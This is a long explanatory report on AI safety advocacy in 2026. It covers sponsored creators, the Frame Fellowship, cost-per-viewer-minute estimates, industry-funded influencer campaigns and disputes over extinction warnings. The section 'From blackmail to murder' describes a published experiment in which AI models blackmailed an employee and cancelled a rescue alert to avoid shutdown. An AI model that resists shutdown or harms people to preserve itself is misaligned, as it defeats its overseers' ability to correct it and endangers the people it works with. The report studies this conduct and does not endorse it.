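SciShow's call to action was in its video description, which sent viewers to ControlAI's tools for contacting politicians. A much smaller channel, Siliconversations, worked with ControlAI on "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You", a video about emailing one's representatives. It led to about 2,000 emails from 80,000 views, or one for every 40 views. Michael Trazzi, who made AI videos before he organised marches, gave these numbers in a comment on Abramovitch and Chen's *Early work on “GiveWell for AI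 Safety”* (2025). After talking to people at ControlAI, he added that its collaboration with a far bigger channel, Rational Animations, had produced fewer emails despite many more views. Trazzi thinks this is because Siliconversations talked about almost nothing except sending the email.

### Grants and the Frame Fellowship

By April 2026 the Future of Life Institute had funded 30 projects through its accelerator, and its application form listed a planned budget of $100,000 a month, or $1.2 million a year. If one year's budget had paid for all 30 projects, the average would be about $40,000 each. The true average could be quite different because actual spending may not have matched the plan.

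The Frame Fellowship trains creators as well as paying them. Its first group of 11, picked from more than 150 applicants, spent eight weeks in San Francisco between January and March 2026. The program offered flights, housing, meals, a stipend and help with production, according to *The Frame Fellowship*, a notice for applicants. In return, 60% of what the fellows made in those weeks had to be about AI's effects on society.

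A fellow could meet the 60% requirement without ever mentioning extinction, because videos about automation at work counted towards it just as videos about catastrophe did. Janet Oganah, who posts on TikTok as JatGPT to an audience that is about 70% women, mostly discusses AI in relation to work. She told the Inquirer that being in San Francisco "makes you realize who is not in the room".

In *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety* (2026), one of Frame's founders reports that the fellows made more than 260 pieces of content, with an estimated 7 million views. The average was about 27,000 views each, though a few popular pieces could account for most of the total. After the programme, 60% of the fellows got funding or contracts from organisations including the Future of Life Institute and ControlAI. ControlAI was also a partner in the fellowship, according to a participant's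 fundraising page on Manifund, a site where donors fund such projects. Fellows who hoped for a contract afterwards therefore had a reason to please ControlAI, whether or not it reviewed their scripts.

Frame's second group had 14 fellows and ran for ten weeks from September to November. *Meet the Fellows* (2026) shows that six of them were each to work with an AI organisation, such as the Center for AI Safety or the Midas Project. Frame's founder had offered such organisations the chance to "embed promising fellows to amplify your messages". A creator embedded in this way is closer to a press officer than to an independent YouTuber, which makes disclosure more important.

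### What a dollar buys

The careers organisation 80,000 Hours spent about $126,000 on one video for its channel AI in Context, mostly on staff time. Rational Animations has spent about $4.4 million in total. Marcus Abramovitch, who recommends grants for Manifund, and Austin Chen, who works there, wanted to know which channels gave donors the most for their money. Their inspiration was GiveWell, which estimates how much good charities do per dollar.

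Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer-minute:

quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

They then divide the total by what the videos cost, including the value of unpaid work and minus any revenue. If a creator didn't supply viewing data, they assumed that the average viewer watched 33% of a video. The three weights are matters of judgement:

- **Qa** is the value of the audience. A person picked at random from the whole world counts as 1, and people with more influence or more useful skills count for more.
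- **Qf** is how well the video conveys an important message. The benchmark is the average video by Robert Miles, a British YouTuber who explains AI safety. If two minutes of another video are worth one minute of Miles's, its Qf is 0.5.
- **Qm** is how closely the message matches what the evaluator wants people to hear, from −1 for the exact opposite to 1 for a perfect match. Someone who mainly wants viewers to take up careers in AI safety might give a video calling for a pause 0.5.

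Miles's own channel shows how the calculation works. Abramovitch estimated 31.6 million viewer-minutes and a cost of $1 million, based on ten years at $100,000 a year. That makes 31.6 minutes per dollar. He gave Miles's audience a Qa of 12, and the Qf is 1 because Miles is the benchmark. With a Qm of 1, the result is

31.6 × 12 × 1 × 1 ≈ 379 quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar.

Miles then gave better data in the comments. His own channel had 46.4 million minutes of watch time, and his appearances on the channel Computerphile added an estimated 97.3 million. He also thought he had received only about $300,000 in grants. The result changes a great deal depending on which corrections one accepts.

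| Version | Viewer-minutes | Cost | Minutes per dollar | After weighting by 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 31.6 million | $1 million | 32 | 379 |
| Miles's channel, his own data | 46.4 million | $1 million | 46 | 557 |
| Computerphile added | 143.7 million | $1 million | 144 | 1,724 |
| Computerphile added, grants only | 143.7 million | $300,000 | 479 | 5,747 |

The original estimate looks too low, since Miles's own watch-time data should be more accurate than a guess. But the highest figure is an overestimate, because it leaves out the years when Miles funded himself, which Chen said the $1 million was meant to include, and counts Computerphile's viewers but none of its costs. Reasonable estimates for this one channel could still differ by a factor of several.

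Abramovitch compared the channels with buying attention directly. A YouTube advertisement costs about 3 cents for a 15-second view, or roughly 8 viewer-minutes per dollar. Paying people the world's average income to watch would buy about 10. Before weighting, Miles's 32 minutes per dollar is four times the advertisement's figure. After weighting, it is 47 times that figure, so most of his advantage comes from the weighting factor of 12.

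Abramovitch chose that weight partly because almost everyone he asked named Miles first, and three people said they worked in AI safety because of his videos. But about 46 of the 50 or so people he asked were at Mox, a San Francisco venue, or at a local social event called Taco Tuesday, and he accepted that this biased the sample towards San Francisco and AI safety.

The formula's biggest omission is what viewers do afterwards. Measured only in minutes, the Siliconversations video would do badly against a long podcast that nobody acts on. The formula also counts a viewer's hundredth minute as much as the first, though most people probably learn more from the first. One commenter instead ranked the channels by views per dollar, which put Trazzi's TikTok account first with 217, while Miles had 7. Abramovitch had found short videos to be among the weaker investments, so the ranking depends heavily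 on the unit. He had also underestimated how long people watched Trazzi's clips. Corrected viewing data raised the account's figure from 18 to 160 viewer-minutes per dollar, even with Abramovitch's higher estimate of its costs.

A donor would also want to know about channels that failed, which the estimate excludes, and what an additional dollar would achieve rather than the average dollar. The estimate also excludes one-off sponsorships of big channels, so it can't be used to judge whether ControlAI's deal with SciShow was sensible.

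The people who made the estimate had a stake in it. In the newsletter version, *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, Chen disclosed that Manifund already funded such videos and might start a fellowship for creators. He later co-founded Frame. An early pitch, Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators*, described about 120 viewer-minutes per dollar as "an opportunity for attention arbitrage". But Abramovitch and Chen published their spreadsheet and invited people to change the weights, which is how outsiders found the errors.

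### The industry's own creators

In April 2026 a marketing agency called SM4 offered lifestyle influencers $5,000 per video to talk about China and AI on TikTok and Instagram, according to the newsletter *The Influence Machine*. The client was Build American AI, a nonprofit funded by Leading the Future, whose donations QuitGPT wants politicians to refuse. Leading the Future is a super PAC, an American campaign fund that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give money to candidates. It had raised more than $140 million in contributions and commitments from AI executives and investors.

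The brief included sample scripts about China taking American jobs. One ended, "In the AI innovation race, I'm Team USA!!!" The agency wanted women who post about family and lifestyle and whose followers lean left. Those followers might well ignore the same message from a technology investor. ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute also look for creators whom new audiences already trust, but a script dictates more of what a creator says than the institute's list of topics does.

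International Business Times UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* describes an earlier, softer phase of the campaign, in which posts about family routines or personal productivity included some praise for American AI. Some creators declined the work because they disliked the emphasis on China or didn't want to make lifestyle posts political.

*The Influence Machine* says the campaign did not disclose its funding, whereas International Business Times UK says some of the earlier posts carried advertising labels but did not always make the funder clear. Both may be right, because a post can be labelled as an ad without disclosing that the money came from a group with a political aim, or who funds that group. Both accounts rely on reporting by WIRED, so they amount to one source. The problem is milder with ControlAI, which fromjason.xyz could easily identify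 as SciShow's sponsor, though it found ControlAI's own funding opaque.

TikTok has banned paid political advocacy since October 2019, but The Information reported that Mozilla researchers had found more than a dozen influencers with apparent, undisclosed ties to political groups. If TikTok applied its ban strictly, it would probably remove a paid video that asked viewers to write to lawmakers about superintelligence. TikTok might allow a paid video about beating China if it considered the message patriotic rather than political.

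AI companies also pay creators to promote products. *AI Is So Inherently Popular That Companies Are Paying Influencers* (Plunkett, 2026) cites a CNBC report that Microsoft and Google had paid between $400,000 and $600,000 for partnerships lasting several months, according to one unnamed person who knew about the deals. Megan Lieu, who posts about business, said her largest sponsorship had come from Anthropic but did not reveal the amount. Her biggest contracts are usually worth around $30,000.

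| Payer | What it pays for | Known sum | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Grants to creators | $100,000 a month, planned | Creators must disclose the support |
| ControlAI | Sponsored videos | Unknown | Critics could identify the sponsor |
| Build American AI | Scripted influencer videos | $5,000 per video, offered | Funder often unclear |
| Microsoft and Google | Long partnerships to promote AI | $400,000 to $600,000 per deal | Unknown |

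A single $500,000 partnership would use up five months of the institute's planned budget for creators. The closest price comparison between two political messages is on TikTok. Trazzi asked donors for $2,000 a week and posted about one clip a day, or less than $300 a clip, compared with Build American AI's $5,000. Trazzi's clips came mostly from other people's interviews and were cheaper to make. The influencers were also selling access to large audiences, so the gap doesn't mean Build American AI overpaid.

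Safety groups spend more on conventional campaigns than on creators. *Protect what's human* (Combs, 2026) reports an $8 million advertising campaign by the Future of Life Institute and its allies. Another safety group, Public First Action, announced $15 million to support Republican politicians who back rules for AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans*. The two campaigns and a year of creator grants total about $24 million, roughly a sixth of what Leading the Future had raised.

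That comparison leaves out earlier spending. The Inquirer reports that wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over the past decade on nonprofits and grants to make elite institutions take extinction risk seriously. The industry's side has more to spend on this election cycle, but the safety movement is also well funded.

### The charge of manufactured panic

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's negative feelings about the technology. He has since launched his own super PAC. The conservative writer Leslie Eastman made a similar charge in the title of *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots* (2026), which is about "a small but vocal contingent" that marched outside OpenAI and Anthropic. Some investors think China pays Americans to oppose data centres. WNYC's *The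 theory taking the rich by storm* reports that this idea is spreading "despite a lack of evidence".

Sacks has a better case than the China theorists, because the safety groups' funding is real and they do coordinate. The same few organisations train creators, hire them afterwards and supply the research they talk about. *Meet the Fellows* says that Irreplaceable, the group behind the "Freeze AI Now" walkout, "originated from the Center for AI safety", and lists one of its strategists among the fellows. KQED had described Irreplaceable as created by climate activists and civil-rights and union leaders. Both descriptions can be true, but someone who had heard only KQED's would probably not guess that the group grew out of an AI safety organisation.

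The sponsors' own research also supports their critics' case. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk last among its concerns about AI, below job losses and damage to human relationships. Miotti's "awareness gap" also means that most people aren't yet worried about extinction. The sponsors therefore can't say that their extinction videos only respond to an existing fear, although it is legitimate to pay for a campaign to raise concern, as health charities do for little-known diseases.

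The super PACs add that the regulations the safety movement favours would help Anthropic, whose early investors included Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, two of the movement's most important donors. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and criticises its safety practices, denies that safety advocates raise the alarm to help AI companies. But he sees "a real risk" that many of them are too cosy with the companies to propose anything that would hurt the companies much.

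Carl Brown goes further and says that ControlAI feels to him like "a propaganda arm of the AI industry", which contradicts Sacks's account of whom the money serves. Brown's description is also hard to reconcile with ControlAI's call for a worldwide ban on superintelligence, which several of the largest AI companies are trying to build. The group says it has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and their staff on the need for such a ban.

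The creators' strongest defence is their sincerity. The Manifund applicant, Miles and Trazzi all plainly believe what they say, and Miles began making videos with his own money. Their claim to independence is weaker, because sponsors choose which sincere people get a bigger audience. The Future of Life Institute's disclosure rule is better than anything reported about Build American AI, but it is unclear from the rule alone how often creators follow it or how many viewers notice the disclosures.

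The claim that paid creators caused the public's hostility to AI doesn't fit the size or timing of the spending. American opinion turned against data centres in February and March 2026, while Frame's first fellows were still on their course. The fellows got an estimated 7 million views. Coxon's opening post got about 24 times as many in five days without any known payment, although a video usually holds attention for longer than a post.

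The Future of Life Institute's advertising campaign is a more plausible cause, since it began in February. At Abramovitch's rate of 8 minutes per dollar, $8 million would buy 64 million viewer-minutes, or about 11 seconds for each person in the United States. That could have influenced some people, but electricity bills and plans for nearby data centres affected their lives more directly.

Paid creators probably matter more in spreading the narrower belief that AI could kill everyone. Fewer people had heard that argument, so a sponsored video was more likely to be someone's first encounter with it. The spending may also have changed how politicians hear the warnings. Merve Hickok, who runs the nonprofit Center for AI & Digital Policy, told the Inquirer that money on both sides has polarised the field. In her view, policymakers now treat AI safety as something to embrace or resist, when AI's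 effects on civil rights need more of their attention.

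## How the message changes as it spreads

The Frame Fellowship's first course ended in Berkeley with a panel on how to talk to ordinary people about AI catastrophe. One speaker was Jeffrey Ladish, who worked on security at Anthropic until 2022 and later founded Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies how AI can evade human control. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that he warned the creators against terms such as "recursive self-improvement" (AI that builds better AI, which then does the same) and "mesa-optimizers" (systems that develop their own goals during training). "No one will understand you," he told them. Ladish had practised on strangers in bars, airports and Ubers, and found that when he said "I think we might all die," they wanted to hear more.

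Ladish's plain version is no less accurate than the jargon. He kept "I think" and "might", so he is still describing a risk. But he left out the mechanism and said nothing about who is responsible or what to do. This hardly matters in a taxi, where the other person can ask, but people who read a placard or a video title can't, and many never look any further.

Sociologists use the word frame for a message's account of what the problem is, who is to blame and what should be done. FSCJ's *Theoretical Perspectives on Social Movements*, a textbook chapter, adds the call to action, meaning what the listener personally should do. Snow, Rochford and colleagues (1986), in *Frame Alignment Processes, Micromobilization, and Movement Participation*, drew on fieldwork with religious, peace and neighbourhood movements to identify four ways in which movements adjust a frame to win people over:

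- They join two compatible frames that different groups had held separately (bridging).
- They make an existing frame clearer or more intense. Snow and colleagues call this amplification, but it has nothing to do with how many people see the message.
- They extend the frame to grievances that matter to possible supporters but weren't part of the original cause (extension).
- They replace the old account of the problem with a new one (transformation).

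Ladish made an existing frame clearer. A campaign can do several of these things at once, and the scheme doesn't predict which will work.

### From "blackmail" to "murder"

Drew Spartz, who runs the YouTube channel Species, gave the creators in Berkeley a more extreme example. His video about an Anthropic experiment, titled "No, Seriously, an AI Blackmailed a Researcher To Avoid Shutdown", flopped. He then changed "blackmail" to "murder", retitling it "It Begins: An AI Literally Attempted Murder To Avoid Shutdown", and by his account it went on to get 10 million views.

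Anthropic published the experiment in June 2025. Its researchers put 16 models from several companies into simulated workplaces. In the best-known scenario, an employee planned to shut the model down and the model had the means to blackmail him. According to Fortune (2025), Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him 96% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta did so 80% of the time. Live Science's *Threaten an AI chatbot and it will lie, cheat* reports a rate of 12% for Meta's Llama 4.

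"Murder" refers to a harsher scenario. An executive is trapped in a server room where the temperature and lack of oxygen will be fatal, which sets off an emergency alert. The model can cancel the alert so that nobody comes. Spartz's reference list, *Sources for No, Seriously, an AI Blackmailed a Researcher To Avoid Shutdown*, cites Anthropic's appendix for the results. Claude Opus and GPT-4.1 left the executive to die more than half the time, and DeepSeek, Gemini and Claude Sonnet did so more than 90% of the time.

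"Murder" is a reasonable word for that choice, since a person who cancelled a rescue so that a colleague would die could well face a murder charge. Live Science's headline phrase, "let you die", makes a deliberate act sound like inaction. But "literally attempted" is misleading, because the executive did not exist and nobody was in danger. The researchers had written the whole scenario, including the model's motive, means and opportunity. Anthropic called the setup "extremely contrived" and did not think anyone would deploy current models that way.

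The video gave a better account of the experiment than its title did. About 40 seconds in, Spartz describes the experiment as a "sting operation". He later mentions that blackmail fell from 96% to 37% when the researchers told the model not to jeopardise human safety or use people's personal affairs as leverage. He also says that Claude Opus 4 used blackmail 6.5% of the time when it believed it was in a test and 55% of the time when it believed the situation was real. The researchers inferred those beliefs from what the model wrote, so the result doesn't show what it would do in a real office, but it is evidence against the idea that the model misbehaved only because it recognised a test.

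The best defence of the new title is that it brought millions of views to a video with a long list of sources. But people who scrolled past the video saw only the title's claim that an AI had tried to kill someone, which is false. If one display in twenty led to a view, a rate made up for illustration, 10 million views would mean about 190 million displays without a view.

The effect of the word itself is uncertain, because Spartz retitled only one video, once. *AI's go rogue in the service of self-preservation* (Playing in the World Game, 2025) reposted a transcript in which he opens with "By now, you've probably seen the headlines." Those headlines were about blackmail, so the original title offered people a story they already knew. The lethal scenario was less familiar, but it was not quite the buried detail that the Inquirer describes, because Fortune had covered it in June and Spartz's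 own list cites a Newsweek article about it.

Spartz has since turned to stories about how superhuman AI might take over, because they evoke "the most primal caveman emotion". Because these stories are about the future, viewers can't check them against a published experiment, as they can with the murder video.

Estimates and quotations can also become stronger as people repeat them. In its press release for the London march of February 2026, PauseAI included the claim that "most experts" put the chance of extinction at 10 to 50% if companies build superintelligence, and a comparison with Russian roulette (a one-in-six chance of death, or about 17%). The typical researcher in the 2022 survey answered only 5% or 10%, depending on the question. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the survey did not assume that anyone would build superintelligence, but "most experts" still looks like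 an exaggeration.

Demis Hassabis's position on a pause similarly became firmer in retelling. One London marcher recalled that when someone asked Hassabis whether he would back a pause if everyone else stopped too, his exact words were "I think so". According to PauseAI's press release, he stated that he would support a pause in principle. Real Media's *Pull the Plug* said he had "announced" his support and omitted the condition that everyone else stop too.

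### Joining causes on a march

The placards in London ranged from complaints about slop (low-quality AI-generated content) to warnings of extinction. Outside Google DeepMind, PauseAI's Maxime Fournes told the marchers that they had different concerns but had "all arrived at the same conclusion: slow down", Transformer reports.

PauseAI wanted to halt the development of new frontier systems, while Pull the Plug campaigned mainly against harm from existing products, which would stay on sale during such a pause. One speaker, who had won a class action against Apple over its App Store pricing, hardly mentioned AI. In the discussions afterwards, according to one participant, half the people at one table worried mostly about extinction and the other half about other things. People at another table reported that they could all agree on one point, which was that users should be able to hide the AI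 buttons in apps like WhatsApp.

Two marchers had opposite complaints. sayyesdono disliked the "Doomer anti AGI rhetoric" and thought the speakers were hyping the technology. Another, who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, heard mostly generic left-wing hostility to big tech and was reluctant to attend another march run jointly with similar groups. The organisers call the march "a great success of coalition building" between two historically opposed camps in *One year of PauseAI UK*. Both complaints are compatible with that, since a coalition march is bound to include messages some members dislike.

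When a passing lawyer asked the Extinction Rebellion volunteer on the march about her biggest fears, she thought of warfare and surveillance but began with data centres, because they seemed easier to explain to a stranger. Ladish, faced with the same choice, had begun by talking about death.

Her article for Extinction Rebellion UK links the march to the group's three demands: tell the truth, act now and decide together, for example through citizens' assemblies. She never mentions the risk of human extinction. She still calls for a "pause", but hers would last until people had decided together what to build, while PauseAI's would last until developers could prove their systems safe. A public vote could end her pause in a year but would have no effect on PauseAI's.

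### The declaration and its missing signatory

The Future of Life Institute brought together groups that were much further apart. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, published in March 2026, contains 33 principles. Its endorsers include Donald Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, and labour and evangelical leaders.

The institute's head of communications, Ben Cumming, told the Inquirer that this was the only issue on which Bannon, Nader, Beck and Bernie Sanders were "fighting for the same thing". The newspaper described them as endorsers of the declaration, but Sanders was not on the list of endorsers in May 2026. The list did include Progressive Democrats of America, a group that had urged him to run for president. Sanders also opposes superintelligence, so Cumming's broader point holds.

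Only one of the 33 principles would prohibit superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public buy-in. These conditions are almost the same as in the institute's October 2025 statement, but the reasons are different. The October signatories' warnings included potential human extinction, according to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*. The declaration doesn't mention extinction and presents the main danger as a "race to replace" people as creators, counsellors, caregivers and workers. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* quotes a supporter as saying that superintelligence "by definition, can replace every human job".

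This comes close to what Snow and colleagues call transformation. The demand for a ban remains, but the claim that AI might kill people is no longer given as a reason, leaving only the claim that AI would replace them.

The change gives each ally something to endorse. Religious conservatives can support the principle on family and community bonds, and unions can support the one on shared prosperity. Some of the principles are specific enough to become law, such as criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm. Others, such as the principle that AI should create "authentic value", would be very hard to enforce. One endorser, the Project Liberty Institute, added a note that some provisions on liability and competition "will need elaboration".

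In a poll of 1,004 likely voters published on the declaration's website, 69% wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe, almost as many as the 73% who wanted children protected from manipulative AI. This raises the question of whether the call for a ban needed to be combined with other concerns. Yet existential risk came last in the Seismic Foundation's ranking of public worries. Both findings could be right if many people agree with a ban when a pollster asks but rarely think about it otherwise. In that case, the campaign doesn't need to talk about jobs and children to persuade people that a ban is sensible, but it may need to do so to get them to act.

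### Insiders' words in a populist campaign

Irreplaceable put quotations headed "In their own words…" near the top of its page for the October walkout. These include Evan Hubinger's estimate, Jacob Coxon's accusation about gambling with lives, and a post by the OpenAI researcher Leo Gao, "i think ai might kill everyone and we need to slow down". Further down, Irreplaceable accuses the people building AI of stealing work, destroying jobs, wrecking the climate and surveilling communities.

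The quotations are good evidence that insiders fear extinction, but they aren't evidence about jobs or the climate. A reader who moves quickly from one list to the other may still feel that the companies have admitted to every harm listed.

Irreplaceable also left out important parts of the quotations. Axios reported that Hubinger followed his estimate with "I believe Anthropic is trying its best", which Irreplaceable omitted. It quoted Sam Altman as saying that AI progress could go very badly in two ways, but included only the first, losing control of the future to AI.

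Campaigns routinely shorten quotations, and leaving out Hubinger's opinion of his employer doesn't change his estimate, but it does change who is to blame. By his account, people who are doing their best still don't know how to make superintelligence safe. In Irreplaceable's version, the problem is that chief executives, rather than the public, are deciding the future of AI. Public control would not solve the technical problem, since an elected government could also build an unsafe system. The two accounts do overlap, though, because public control might stop the race.

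Bernie Sanders combined the same worries in a different order in *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, a Wall Street Journal article that appears under the line "It kills jobs, equality, connection, democracy and maybe the human race." Extinction comes last and is the only item with a "maybe". Irreplaceable starts with the insiders' fear of death, and Sanders's order is closer than Irreplaceable's order is to Seismic's ranking of public concerns.

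Stop AI is the clearest example of extension. In a document from around the start of 2025, it demanded only that governments permanently ban AGI. It argued that no experiment could show that a system smarter than all of humanity would stay safe forever, so nobody should ever build one. By November 2026, its demands also covered data centres, schools, labour and the military. The original argument supports none of these additions, because whether superintelligence would stay safe forever has no bearing on, for example, what schools should do about chatbots.

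### What each demand would require

The groups' slogans are similar, but their demands would require different people to act.

| Demand | Who would have to act | How anyone would know |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional pause | The heads of all the major AI companies | They make the promise in public; an actual pause would need outside checks |
| Treaty to pause AI | Governments, including those of the United States and China | They ratify a text and allow inspections |
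| Freeze | Congress and the president, unless companies stop by themselves | Depends on which version of the demand one uses |
| Binding citizens' assemblies | National governments and legislatures | An assembly meets and the government carries out its decisions |
| Stop AI's list of November 2026 | Governments, and probably planning authorities, schools, employers and armed forces | Each item needs its own test |

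People can disagree about whether a company has agreed to a conditional pause, even though this demand looks easiest to check because anyone can read what a chief executive has promised. Sloan quotes a post in which the Anthropic Institute, part of the company, wrote that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other leading developers verifiably did so too. That is an expectation rather than a commitment, it allows for slowing instead of stopping, and it isn't a statement by the chief executive. It would be fair for Stop the AI Race to say its demand was unmet and for Anthropic to say it had mostly met it. PauseAI UK's demand in London was easier to meet, because it asked only for public support for a pause "in principle".

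Checking whether the companies had stopped would be much harder. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the labs want neutral, government-backed guidance to verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules.

A treaty has a clearer endpoint but needs far more people to agree. De Simone's *A future worth fighting for* describes how dozens of PauseAI US supporters from 18 states lobbied their representatives in Congress for one. Members of Congress can press for a treaty, but the president has to negotiate it, two-thirds of the Senate has to consent, and other governments have to sign.

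The call for a freeze changed from place to place within two weeks. In *Taking Collective Action to Shape AI Policy* (2026), organisers of a workshop at MIT described a pause "until a plan is established for safety, public oversight, and shared benefits". Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026) reported a call for a national freeze and greater public oversight. KQED described a freeze on "rapid" development and a call for Congress to introduce more thoughtful regulations. Someone could end the freeze by publishing a plan under the MIT wording, while companies might be able to continue development slowly under KQED's.

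None of these three versions mentions other countries. The nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s, which Irreplaceable takes as its model, called for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop together and to verify that they had. Without a similar demand, supporters of an AI freeze have no ready answer to the objection that China would carry on.

A bill that Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September 2026 is more specific. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, it would permanently ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI until a federal regulator has established safety rules, and include an instruction to seek international agreements. It would be clear when the pause had ended, but the regulator could end it early by writing lax rules.

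The demand for a citizens' assembly differs from the other demands because it specifies who should decide, but not what they should decide. An assembly might hear the experts and vote for faster development. Pull the Plug would then have got what it asked for, but PauseAI would not. The model assembly held after the London march can't show how a real one would vote, because its members had chosen to attend a protest against AI companies.

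### What a broader message costs

The argument for a broad message is mainly that it brings in organisations with supporters they can mobilise. Irreplaceable's partners for the walkout included National Nurses United, the climate group Sunrise Movement and Women's March, all of which can ask their supporters to turn up. Few of those supporters would have joined a group devoted to superintelligence. Transformer also reports that research by Social Change Lab found autonomous weapons to be the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat, so even a campaign about extinction may do better to start with a different issue.

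A long list of demands lets politicians choose the easiest one to meet. A government could pass a law on children's chatbots and claim it had listened to the whole coalition. Parents would have won something worthwhile and might reasonably stop protesting, while the labs kept training larger models. The demand for a conditional pause has the opposite weakness, because it is so narrow that company bosses can satisfy it with a one-sentence statement.

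Gaining some allies can also mean losing others. The Extinction Rebellion volunteer ended her article by inviting readers to another march, and linked climate justice with racial and migrant justice. Few of Steve Bannon's listeners would accept that invitation. The declaration avoids this problem because its endorsers only have to sign it, and don't have to listen to each other's speeches as marchers do.

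Groups could limit the damage by allowing many reasons for one precise demand. A nurse, an illustrator and someone who fears extinction can support the same pause for different reasons, as long as they agree on what would end it. Sanders's article and bill come closest to this, since the article lists many grievances and the bill proposes a few legal measures. The freeze campaign kept its slogan intact across dozens of rallies but lost the explanation of when the freeze would end, which is the part a company or government would have to obey.

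## The quarrel over extinction warnings

Some of the AI industry's fiercest critics want people to stop warning about extinction. Several said so in September 2026, while Jacob Coxon's thread was spreading. Like the marchers, they want governments to restrain AI companies, but they think warnings like Coxon's help those companies.

Critics of extinction warnings have two main arguments. The first is that the warnings distract people from the harm AI is already doing. The second is that they work as advertising, because a product that could end the world sounds very powerful. Many critics combine the two, but each argument needs its own test, since a warning could distract lawmakers without selling anything.

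### The factions

*The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026) describes a range of competing voices rather than two opposing sides. Much of the disagreement is about whether AI might cause extinction and whether governments should restrain the companies. The first four camps in this table come from Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes*, and the last two are additions.

| Camp | Examples | Takes extinction seriously? | Wants the companies restrained? |
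|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | Eliezer Yudkowsky, Yoshua Bengio | Yes | Yes, but its members disagree about how |
| Ethics and bias | Timnit Gebru, Joy Buolamwini | Mostly not | Yes, because of present harms |
| Tech Right | Marc Andreessen, David Sacks | No | No |
| MAGA base | Steve Bannon, Marjorie Taylor Greene | Some do | Yes, because of jobs, children and religious values |
| Independent sceptics | Gary Marcus, Cal Newport | No | Yes |
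| Heads of AI companies | Dario Amodei, Sam Altman | In public, yes | Partly: they support a slowdown, to varying degrees |

Justen works at a journalism centre funded by Coefficient Giving, a major donor to AI safety, and discloses this.

The quarrel over extinction warnings is mostly between the AI safety camp and people who doubt the extinction risk but still want AI companies restrained. The two sides would often support each other's bills.

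### The distraction argument

Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, doesn't try to work out whether the executives are sincere. Whatever they believe, she argues, talk of existential risk is "a highly convenient way" to avoid dealing with harms that people already know about. Her argument goes roughly like this:

1. The public, reporters and lawmakers have limited attention to give to AI.
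2. Warnings about extinction take up a large share of it.
3. Data centres, surveillance, AI weapons and lost work therefore get less.
4. The companies responsible for those harms come under less pressure to stop.

Lennard also finds it suspicious that Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk all called for a slowdown just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines. But a simpler explanation is that Coxon had posted a few days earlier and reporters wanted a response. Altman and Amodei had also signed a statement about extinction in 2023, long before that opposition formed.

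The journalist Kat Tenbarge lists pollution, disinformation and "nudification" (using AI to make fake nude pictures of real people) among the harms that continue while people discuss the apocalypse. Tenbarge (2026) adds in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all* that extinction warnings also do harm by "terrorizing the public". After she shared a sceptical thread about Coxon, anxious readers sent her many messages.

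Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist whom Google fired in 2020, made a more technical objection, telling the AI Now Institute that the industry's basic mistake is to build one giant model for every purpose, a "machine god". Engineers can test a speech recogniser because they know what it should output, but a chatbot accepts any input and can produce any output, so in her view it is "never going to be safe". Her example is Whisper, an OpenAI speech model that doctors use to transcribe patient notes. It turned a remark about someone wearing a necklace into a statement that he had a "terror knife" and had killed people.

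Gebru argues that talk of superintelligence makes a badly designed product look cleverer than it is. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she accuses Musk, Altman and Amodei of presenting "faulty, unreliable systems" as all-knowing while lobbying to regulate themselves. She thinks they want to avoid liability under existing laws. If she is right, such talk distracts from harms that courts can address now, such as a false medical record, without first deciding whether superintelligence is possible.

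### Whether extinction deserves the attention

Something is a distraction only if it deserves less attention than it gets. Lennard's argument therefore depends on whether the danger is real, even if it doesn't depend on what the executives believe. If the chance of extinction is close to zero, almost any time spent on it is wasted, but if the chance is 10%, the focus on data centres may be the distraction.

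In 2023, *Nature* published an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to it, argues that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. A 1% chance of killing 8 billion people, for example, amounts to 80 million expected deaths. This argument won't persuade someone who puts the chance far below 1%. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, calls extinction scenarios "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" and thinks the constant focus on them has made AI's real problems worse.

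People in the AI safety camp also reply that present harms and extinction can have the same causes. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the harms of existing AI may make other existential risks worse. For example, AI-generated disinformation could make it harder for governments to respond to a pandemic. Gebru, who complains about machines that try to do everything, also has more in common with supporters of a pause than either side usually admits. Both object to companies building general systems that nobody can properly specify or test, and if developers built only the small, single-purpose models she favors, they would not be building superintelligence.

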